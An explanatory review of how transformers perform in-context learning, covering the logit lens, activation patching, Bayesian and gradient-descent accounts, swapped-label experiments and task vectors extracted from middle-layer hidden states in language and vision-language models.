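# How transformers infer a task from examples: task vectors in language and vision-language models

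## Inferring a task from examples: the setting and the tools

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The opening example in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) is the line "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which such a model can continue with "Yellow". To do so, the model has to infer that the word after each arrow is the color of the food before it, that the same relation should hold for corn, and that the answer should be a single capitalized word. The prompt contains no instruction, no mention of color, and no explanation of the arrow, and nothing in it marks the first two pairs as examples or the last word as a question. With other pairs in the prompt, the same model would continue "France" with "Paris" or "cat" with "cats".

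This is in-context learning (ICL), in which a model performs a task shown by examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Each input-output pair is a demonstration, and a prompt with n of them is an n-shot prompt. "Corn" is the query, the new input that the model must produce an output for. The arrow is the delimiter token, which separates input from output. An explanation of ICL must cover how the network infers the relation from the pairs and in what form it represents the relation while applying it to "corn".

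### What counts as in-context learning

The term "in-context learning" (ICL) took on its present meaning when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They contrasted ICL with fine-tuning, which updates a model's weights on thousands of labeled examples or more. GPT-3 instead received its demonstrations as plain text, usually 10 to 100 of them, because no more would fit in its 2,048-token window. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration added and 71.2% with several.

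Brown and colleagues describe two nested loops. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights. The inner loop runs within a single pass over a prompt and changes only the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each input. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the inner loop learns a new task from scratch or only recognizes one from training. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses this picture.

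Other definitions are based on whether context improves prediction. In their course notes *In-context Learning*, Atkinson and Harsha (2024) define ICL as a fall in loss (the penalty for poor predictions) as examples enter the prompt. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, do not require examples. They compare the best possible predictor that sees everything so far with the best one that sees only the current item and its position in the sequence. Wherever the predictor with the full context does better, they argue, training on such sequences will produce some kind of ICL. By this standard, a model is also learning in context when it resolves a pronoun, follows an instruction or extends a time series.

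Lampinen and colleagues consider lists of pairs a narrow case, in which the useful structure is a relation that repeats across the pairs. The pairs may share one relation, such as "capital of", or they may attach arbitrary labels, such as 1 to dogs and 2 to cats, and the two call for different kinds of reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues complain that research on mechanisms has concentrated on this narrow case, and the complaint has some merit. For instance, the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues all have one-token answers. A mechanism that explains how a model does these tasks may not explain how it picks up a style of argument from a long document.

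### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. From then on every token position has a running vector of constant length, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers of the network pass information to one another by adding to it. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the update at one position is

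hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, mₗ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), and aₗⱼ is the output of its jth attention head. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 448 heads. The largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, has 80 layers of 64 heads, for a total of 5,120.

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position, called the attention query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the current position's attention query with the key of every position up to and including the current one, and converts these scores into weights that sum to one. The weights determine how much each position contributes to an average of the values, which carry the information being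 moved. An output matrix then maps this average back to the width of the residual stream.

In textbook descriptions, a layer joins the results of all its heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. This equivalence lets researchers isolate a single head's contribution, average it over many prompts, or add it to that of another head. Function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few heads, depend on this equivalence.

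The MLP is a small two-layer network with a nonlinear step in the middle. It processes each position separately, typically expanding the vector to about four times its width and then shrinking it again (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024, *Formulation*). It can therefore transform information already at a position but cannot use information from other positions.

In the corn example, the residual stream at the final arrow starts as the embedding of "→", which is the same vector as at the two earlier arrows, apart from position. It has to end up as a vector that yields "Yellow". Only attention heads can bring in information about corn, or about apples and red, from other positions. The position of "Corn" can also draw on the demonstrations, since they come before it. But the model produces its answer from the vector at the final arrow, so anything it computes about the task elsewhere must reach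 that vector to affect the output. Many ICL experiments therefore examine the final arrow.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. The model has answered correctly if "Yellow" has the highest probability.

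### Reading a middle layer: the logit lens

Because the residual stream keeps the same width throughout and every layer only adds to it, nothing prevents a researcher from applying the final step early. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 under the name "logit lens". In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, with U for the unembedding matrix, the logit lens computes

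logits = LayerNorm(hₗ) U

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step in any case. The formula amounts to setting everything that the remaining layers would have added to zero. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites findings that such projections can contain facts that a model has explicit instructions not to reveal, so the lens can bring up information that is missing from the output.

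Hendel and colleagues applied the lens to a middle layer of LLaMA 13B, at the arrow, after demonstrations of French-to-English translation. The ten highest-scoring tokens included "English", which appeared nowhere in the prompt, but also "Mason", "gram" and "Santi". A reader who already knows the task will pick the relevant word out of such a list, so the lens is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

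The lens also fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's real one by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. The failures may be partly due to layers representing the same feature in different ways. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens learns a linear correction and an offset for each layer, fitted to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the final one. It gives much better predictions. Gibberish from the plain logit lens is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the relevant information.

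### Changing an activation: patching

Even when the logit lens gives a clear reading, the model may not use the information that the researcher has read. Probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect some property in a model's activations, have the same limitation, because a probe can succeed using features that play no part in the model's computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore classifies the logit lens and probing as correlational methods and activation patching as a causal one.

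Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with one saved from another. It needs two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behavior of interest, as the corn prompt does. The corrupted prompt resembles it but spoils the behavior, for instance by shuffling the outputs so that foods and colors no longer match. The researcher

1. runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations;
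2. runs it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrites one activation (the residual stream at a certain layer and position, say, or the output of one head) with the saved one;
3. checks how far the probability of "Yellow" has recovered, and repeats the procedure for other activations.

If patching restores the answer, the patched activation caused the change, since the researcher changed nothing else. A full sweep takes one run per component, so testing every head of GPT-J on a single pair of prompts takes 448 runs. Researchers often screen the components with attribution patching, a faster approximation, and then test the best candidates with activation patching.

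*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is more cautious about causal claims from patching than *Agentic Large Language Models*, which calls them definitive. The reasons for caution apply to almost every experiment with task vectors. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether they are enough to restore the behavior. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the behavior needs the original activations. The two tests can give different results. If the output requires both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behavior, but restoring only one doesn't recover it because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the behavior, and corrupting only one does no harm. Real models contain components that can substitute for each other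 in this way. When researchers disabled an important head, a backup head made up for roughly 70% of the loss, so the disabled head looked less important than it was.

Patching also locates only the components that handle what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that deal with language. This limitation is easy to overlook when the demonstrations are shuffled. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on six tasks, using queries that it answered correctly after ten intact demonstrations. With shuffled outputs it still answered 39.1% of them correctly, against 5.5% with no demonstrations. Shuffled pairs evidently still convey a good deal, probably including what kind of word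 the answer should be, and patching between intact and shuffled prompts will tend to miss the components that handle this information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found more generally, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the corruption method and the metric can change what patching appears to find.

In a variant called injection, the researcher takes a vector from a run with demonstrations and puts it into a run without any, such as the bare prompt "Corn →", either replacing the activation there or adding to it. If the model now outputs "Yellow", the vector must have supplied the task, because nothing else in the run could have. Most of the evidence for task vectors, which are single hidden states that represent a demonstrated rule, is of this kind. It shows that the vector is sufficient for the model to perform the task, but not whether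 the model relies on the same vector when the prompt includes demonstrations.

### Images in the sequence

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. An image has no entry in the vocabulary, so the model converts it into vectors of the same width as the token embeddings and places them in the sequence alongside the text. Each vector starts its own residual stream, and attention heads can draw on it as they would on a word. A demonstration can then consist of a photograph of a persimmon followed by the word "orange", and everything said above about heads, patching and the final delimiter also applies.

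VLMs differ in where the image vectors come from. In late fusion, engineers train an adapter between an existing vision encoder and an existing language model, and sometimes then briefly train the whole model. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) studies two models of this type. LLaVA-v1.5 projects visual features into the representation space of the language model Vicuna, and Idefics2 builds on the language model Mistral. In early fusion, one network trains on images and text together from the start. The paper's example is Mantis-Fuyu, which turns raw image patches into vectors with a single linear projection instead of a separate vision encoder.

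The distinction between early and late fusion affects how to explain any similarity between a task shown in pictures and the same task shown in words. The language model inside a late-fusion VLM could already perform tasks from text before it received any images, so the VLM may have inherited its way of representing tasks from that model. An early-fusion model had no text-only stage, so any similarity there would have to come from the joint training. The comparison is limited, however, because Luo and colleagues have only one early-fusion model and two late-fusion ones, and of those two only Idefics2 can learn from image demonstrations.

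## Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from its demonstrations or only recognizes one that it knows from training. Recognition may be enough when a prompt pairs "France" with "Paris" and "Japan" with "Tokyo". Training text often mentions countries together with their capitals, so the pairs only have to indicate that the task is to name capitals and not currencies. When a prompt pairs favorable film reviews with "foo" and unfavorable ones with "bar", the model has to learn the link from the pairs, because no ordinary text links praise with "foo".

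### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat recognition as a choice among tasks that the model already knows. Each task has a prior, its probability before any demonstration, and the demonstrations reweight the tasks by how well each one explains them. In simplified form,

p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, task)

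where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of the ith demonstration. Rescaling the right-hand side so that it sums to one over all tasks gives the posterior, the probability of each task after the demonstrations.

Suppose the two candidate tasks are identity (repeat the word), with a prior of 0.6, and past tense, with a prior of 0.4. Each task gives a probability of 0.99 to an output that fits it and 0.01 to one that does not.

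- "cut → cut" fits both. The products are 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 and 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396, and rescaling returns 0.6 and 0.4. The example has changed nothing.
- "go → went" fits only past tense. The products are now 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396, so past tense rises to 0.396 / 0.402, or about 0.985.

The prediction for a new verb is the average of the two tasks' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. After these two demonstrations, the probability that "sing →" continues with "sang" should be about 0.975. Examples like "cut → cut" fit both tasks, so they don't help tell them apart. This ambiguity is useful in experiments, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, build prompts around such examples to see which demonstrations a model attends to.

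Xie and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict text behaves this way because documents are coherent. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model has to infer the kind of document to predict its next words well. They model each kind of document, or "concept", as a hidden Markov model, a random process that emits tokens as it moves between hidden states. A few-shot prompt is an unusual document, since biographies do not usually jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration does more to distinguish the right concept from the others than the unusual format does to obscure the difference.

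The proof also assumes that the right concept is among those in the training data. This is the main limitation of the account, because a task with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero after any number of demonstrations. In the full theory, the likelihood covers the whole demonstration, p(xᵢ, yᵢ | task), so the inputs are evidence too, which matters for the experiments below. For example, a list of film reviews interspersed with "positive" and "negative" suggests sentiment classification whether or not the labels are right.

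### What random labels leave intact

To test whether demonstrations need correct labels, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's label set. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, performance usually fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input in the usual way.

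The Bayesian account can accommodate this. A wrong label is evidence against sentiment classification, but stronger evidence against, say, topic classification, which hardly ever produces the word "positive". So sentiment classification remains the best explanation of the prompt, and the model can label the query using what it learned in training.

However, this finding has a limited scope. In a two-label task, random labels are right half the time. The small set of labels in a classification task also provides much of the information needed to identify the task. In Todd and colleagues' experiment with GPT-J, the outputs were more varied, and shuffling them eliminated most of the model's correct answers.

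*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly the labels in the demonstrations affect a model's answers. The main task was to classify descriptions as "dog" or "cat", and all eight demonstrations carried the label opposite to the right answer. Accuracy was 12% or less in all six models tested (0.8 to 8 billion parameters), compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight demonstrations had the opposite label, and none right when all eight did. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

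Liu considers the nonsense result inconsistent with the Bayesian account because varied nonsense should carry no information, so the model should fall back on what it knows about dogs. This objection seems weak. If a task includes the set of outputs it allows, nonsense labels are strong evidence about that set, even though they don't show which input goes with which word. The result does rule out any version of the account in which the model identifies the topic and then answers in the words it would normally use.

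Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two abilities their usual names. Task recognition identifies the task from the inputs and the labels, without using the information about which label belongs to which input, and then applies knowledge from training. Task learning picks up a new mapping from the pairs. To separate them, Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

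- GOLD, with the correct labels, allows both.
- RANDOM, with labels drawn at random as in Min and colleagues' experiment, allows only recognition.
- ABSTRACT, with numbers, letters or symbols for labels and no description of the task, calls for learning. Pan and colleagues drew a new assignment of symbols for each prompt, because even "0" has a slight association with "negative".

The models came from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. RANDOM accuracy was above chance even in the smallest models (by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 model with eight demonstrations) and hardly rose with model size or more demonstrations. ABSTRACT accuracy started lower but rose with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words. The gap between GOLD and RANDOM also widened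 with model size, so Min and colleagues' result holds best for the smaller models that made up most of their sample.

It is less clear that ABSTRACT measures whether a model learns a new task. A model could recognize that the inputs are reviews that differ in sentiment and learn only that 1 stands for "positive" in this prompt. Pan and colleagues concede that this might count as an advanced form of recognition. Consistent with this, ABSTRACT accuracy improved less with scale on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) than on sentiment, where the categories are easier to spot.

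### Fitting a mapping that is new

A second account comes from linear regression, where there are no familiar categories to recognize. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, consider demonstrations in which each xᵢ is a vector of numbers and yᵢ is the result of an unknown linear rule, yᵢ = Wxᵢ, with a new W in every prompt. The ordinary way to find W is gradient descent: start with a guess, measure the squared error on the examples, and move W a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For N examples and a step size η, the first step changes W by

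ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the first term in the parentheses vanishes. Applying the new W to the query, and absorbing 1/N into η, gives

ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

An attention head computes the same thing if it uses the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and x_query as the attention query, and skips the softmax that normally turns the scores into weights. One layer of this "linear attention" can therefore perform a step of gradient descent on the demonstrations in a single pass, without changing the network's own weights. The result is a sum of the demonstrations' outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query.

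For instance, suppose the hidden rule is "twice the first number minus the second". The demonstrations are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, and the query is (3, 1). With η = 1, the formula gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, which is correct. This example is favorable because the two inputs do not overlap. Showing the first pair twice would double its contribution and change the result to 11. Preconditioned gradient descent corrects for this by rescaling the step to account for the input distribution. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a proof that an optimally trained linear-attention layer implements one such preconditioned step, and that stacked layers can each perform another.

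Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether trained networks would arrive at this solution. A single linear-attention layer, trained on regression problems with ten examples each, had the same loss as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the hand-built construction after accounting for equivalent forms. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that full transformers converge faster than plain gradient descent can. It is therefore still unclear exactly which algorithm transformers use, even for regression.

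It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. The networks were small, they trained on regression alone, and most of the theory omits the softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. The general form of the answer, a vote among demonstrations weighted by similarity, carries over most easily.

### Where the accounts disagree

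The two accounts are easier to compare in their simplest forms, where recognizing a task is a choice among tasks familiar from training and learning a new one is a single gradient step that starts from zero.

| Change to the demonstrations | Choice among known tasks | One gradient step from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Labels drawn at random | Small loss, since the inputs and label set still identify the task | Near chance, since the votes cancel |
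| Labels replaced with arbitrary symbols | Failure, unless the known tasks include relabeled ones | No change |
| More demonstrations | Gains stop once one task dominates | Gains continue as the fit improves |
| Two familiar labels swapped throughout | No change until the evidence outweighs the prior, then a rapid reversal | A mirror image: 90% accuracy becomes 10% |

Random labels hurt performance only slightly, which supports the view that models choose among known tasks, while the success of large models with arbitrary symbols supports the view that they fit a new task to the examples. But random labels and arbitrary symbols each remove one source of information, and a model with both abilities could use the other. Swapped labels put the two sources in conflict. Under the simple gradient account, reversing the sign of every yᵢ reverses the sign of ŷ.

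### Familiar labels with swapped meanings

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models two-label tasks with 16 demonstrations per class and swapped all the labels, so that positive examples, for instance, were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it mostly, but not entirely, adopted the swapped rule. Google's PaLM got as low as 31%. Smaller models kept much of their ordinary accuracy, and none of the GPT-3 models scored significantly below chance.

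Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions, did not go below chance either, but it did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The tuning evidently helped it learn new names for categories while making the ordinary meanings harder to override. That combination is hard to explain with a single ability that grows with scale.

Work from 2025 and 2026 tests whether small models really cannot make the switch. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot. With eight demonstrations whose labels were swapped, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on movie-review sentiment fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. The paper's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this number is uninformative because the rate counts answers that match both the true label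 and the swapped label, which no answer can do. The 47.4% score does indicate that the model stopped applying the ordinary meanings consistently and did not adopt the new ones. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which is itself evidence for the ordinary task.

Other results suggest that small models can adopt swapped labels in the right conditions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used political texts with category names such as "protest" and "rally", and gave each category's written definition to a different name. Mistral-7B's F1 score (on a scale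 from 0 to 1) for the new assignment was only 0.021 to 0.025 when the demonstrations kept the old names, but 0.485 to 0.704 when the researchers relabeled the same demonstrations to match the new definitions.

Mistral-7B was helped here by definitions that supported the new labels and by demonstrations chosen as the 8 to 20 training texts most similar to the query. With the original labels, a simple majority vote among those neighbors, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement from the demonstrations on two of the datasets. Mistral-7B may therefore have copied the labels of similar texts without working out a general rule. This would resemble the weighted vote in the linear-attention formula, but behavior alone cannot show that the network computes it that way.

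A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that "sentiment with the labels swapped" is just a task with a very low prior. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of one task's probability divided by that of its rivals:

log-odds after N demonstrations = b + γN^(1−α)

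Here b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α makes later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. The formula predicts that behavior will change slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. Bigelow and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows this pattern on a sentiment task with permuted labels when the prompts are long enough. Krishna Kumar's main results use the same model, so its near-chance score after eight demonstrations could be a point partway along the curve.

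Much of this explanation depends on assumptions outside Bayes' rule, though. With the likelihoods of the "cut/go" example, each demonstration would multiply the odds by 99, and four would overcome a prior of a million to one, so eight should have been plenty. The formula fits because Bigelow and colleagues choose γ and α to match the data, and exact updating on independent examples would have α equal to zero. More direct evidence against exact updating comes from tests of the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian's expected future prediction to equal its present one, because any change it expects should already be included in the present prediction. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a 2024 study in which language models violated this property.

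### How the accounts fit together

The two accounts are less opposed than they appear in the table. In linear regression, Bayesian inference with a bell-shaped prior around zero over all possible W leads to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent is one way to approximate the same answer. The Bayesian account describes which predictions the model should make, and the gradient account describes a computation that could produce them. The real difference between the simple forms compared above is the prior, which covers a finite list of known tasks in the Bayesian account and a continuous range of possible tasks in the gradient account.

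Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, show that training can lead a transformer either to recognize a known task or to learn a new one. They trained small transformers from scratch on mixtures of D tasks, using regression rules in one setting and urns with different proportions of colored balls in another. They then compared the networks' predictions with those of two ideal Bayesian predictors. The "memorizing" predictor considers only the D training tasks, while the "generalizing" predictor considers the whole distribution from which those tasks were drawn. The networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when D was small and like the generalizing one when D was large. At intermediate values, they first generalized and then switched to memorizing with further training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain these shifts as a trade-off between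 how well a strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is to implement.

A language model is trained on a vast number of tasks, some very common and others rare, so it would probably show both kinds of behavior. The swapped-label results look like such a mixture. In gradient terms, the step would start from weights that already encode the ordinary meaning of "positive", and swapped demonstrations would have to cancel that meaning before they could reverse it. This extrapolates from small networks, but it explains scores between no change and complete reversal better than either simple account does.

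Some evidence suggests that the two abilities also rely on partly separate components of the model. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined attention heads in models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. They scored each head for recognition by how much of its output lies in the space spanned by the label words' unembedding vectors, which measures how far the head pushes the model toward answering with some label. They scored it for learning by how strongly that part of its output favors the correct label over the others. The heads that ranked highest on the two measures overlapped little, and ablating them affected the two abilities separately. Induction heads, which look for earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next, mostly belonged with the recognition heads. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating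 the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, report that the two abilities compete during pretraining and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

The distinction affects what a compact internal vector would have to contain. For a known task such as "country to capital" or "French to English", the vector only has to identify the task, and the rest of the network can supply the knowledge. For an arbitrary assignment of symbols to categories, the vector would have to contain the assignment, or the model would have to keep attending to the demonstrations.

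## The task vector: one hidden state that stands for the rule

Hendel and colleagues argue that a compact vector of this kind exists for many simple tasks and forms in the residual stream at the last arrow, in a middle layer. They borrow a framework from learning theory, in which a learning algorithm picks one function from a family, h(x; θ), by setting the parameters θ. For linear classifiers, h(x; θ) = θ · x. Once the algorithm has used the examples to set θ, it can discard them. Nearest-neighbor classification, by contrast, keeps every example and compares each new input with all of them. The linear-attention formula of von Oswald and colleagues also compares the query with each demonstration, without first computing the rule W separately.

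For a transformer T, demonstrations S and a query x, the claim is that

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

A compresses the demonstrations into a task vector, θ = A(S), without using the query, and f applies θ to the query without using the demonstrations directly. In the corn example, A would turn the apple and lime pairs into a vector that stands for "color of this food", and f would combine that vector with "corn" to get "Yellow". The architecture doesn't guarantee this separation, because attention heads at the final arrow can attend to both the demonstrations and the query in every layer.

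### Separating the rule from the query

In the version that Hendel and colleagues tested, the first L layers compute θ at the arrow and the remaining layers apply it. An ordinary run cannot isolate these steps. By layer L the arrow's state may already contain information about corn, and after layer L the model can still attend to the apples and limes. The procedure rules out both:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
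2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and replace the residual stream at the arrow after layer L with θ.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

If θ held the answer to the dummy query instead of the rule, the second run would tend to produce "Purple". The later layers can still attend to "Corn", but the prompt has no demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query. This performed poorly, perhaps because the arrow's state only forms normally when there is an input to process.

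The layer L was chosen by testing different layers on held-out data. Accuracy peaked at a similar middle layer in LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, although these models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. Injection works best at this layer, but an ordinary run may finish identifying the task at a different one.

### Other vectors with the same name

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues had already used the term "task vector" for something else in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Their vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task t:

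τₜ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pre-trained

In this formula θ is all the model's weights, so τₜ has billions of entries for a model like LLaMA 7B, whereas the hidden state that Hendel and colleagues extract has 4,096. Computing τₜ requires a round of training. Adding it to the weights changes how the model responds to every prompt, and adding several such vectors can produce a model that performs several tasks. The hidden-state vector comes from a single pass over a prompt, and injecting it changes one position in one run.

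Soft prompts are closer to the hidden-state vector because they are also vectors that steer an unchanged model toward a task. Engineers place them in the input where word embeddings would go, but must first train them by gradient descent on training data. Their success shows that some vector can trigger the task, whereas Hendel and colleagues want to show that the model produces one by itself when it reads examples.

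*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes the same three kinds of task vector, in parameter space, activation space and soft-prompt space. Definitions vary even within activation space, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) notes that these differences have sometimes led to contradictory results.

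### How much the vector recovers

Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks of four types: algorithmic (a → b), translation (bonjour → hello), linguistic (go → going) and factual (France → Paris). They tested the three LLaMA models, GPT-J, and Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Injecting the vector preserved around 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary ICL, while the bare query reached 10% to 20%. For LLaMA 13B, accuracy averaged over all 18 tasks was 87% with demonstrations, 79% with the vector and 15% with neither.

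Results vary more across individual tasks. In Pythia 2.8B, the vector gave 26% accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation, compared with 76% for demonstrations, but the gap was much smaller for Spanish to English (76% against 82%). LLaMA 30B could already name the first letter of a list 96% of the time without demonstrations, so its 98% with the vector says little about the vector's effect. On the next-letter task, the vector did better than the demonstrations in several models, including Pythia 12B (96% against 76%). This is a problem for the equation, which requires the two procedures to give the same outputs. Comparing accuracies also cannot show whether the two procedures make the same mistakes.

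Newer models give similar results on similar tasks. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated the procedure on 14 simple tasks with Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of the tasks, vectors taken from prompts with more demonstrations (up to 32) worked better, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with ordinary few-shot accuracy, as one would expect if A compresses the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, counting the colors or the fruits in a list of three, the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in every model. Qwen3 models also had trouble with these two tasks.

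Accuracy falls further on harder tasks. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared the vector with ordinary ICL, using Llama 3.1 8B and eight demonstrations. The vector scored 88% against 100% for ordinary ICL on converting text to uppercase, 53% against 71% on translation, and 6% against 48% on a reversal task. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA 7B with an injected vector stayed near chance at sorting strings by length, a rule that takes several examples to identify.

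*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) reports the largest test, using 3,096 tasks built from a dataset of instructions. A language model graded Llama-3-8B's answers from 0 to 10. Injection worked best at layer 15, but even there the average score for correctness was below 3. Scores for format were consistently higher, so the vector apparently often conveys what kind of answer to give without conveying enough to find the right one. The figure of 80% to 90% therefore applies to short, familiar mappings with one-token answers, not to ICL in general.

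### What the vector contains

Hendel and colleagues tested whether θ changes with the particular examples by extracting 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. On a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map designed to keep neighboring points together, each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same type lay near one another.

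In LLaMA 13B, the logit lens gave words that describe the task. Besides "English" for French-to-English translation, the top tokens included "alphabet" and "preceding" for the previous-letter task, and "capital" and "cities" for countries and capitals. This pattern was weaker in the other models. In Pythia 12B, the top tokens for translation were single letters and words such as "in" and "the", with nothing about language. In GPT-J, the vector for turning verbs into gerunds gave "getting", "storing" and "working", and the vector for capitals gave mostly the names of cities. These are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task, so they might only reflect a signal about the kind of word to produce.

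For at least one task, though, the vector must contain more than such a signal. The vector for "last letter of the list" raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy from 3% to 100%. Every item in the list is the same kind of word, so the vector must also specify which letter to choose.

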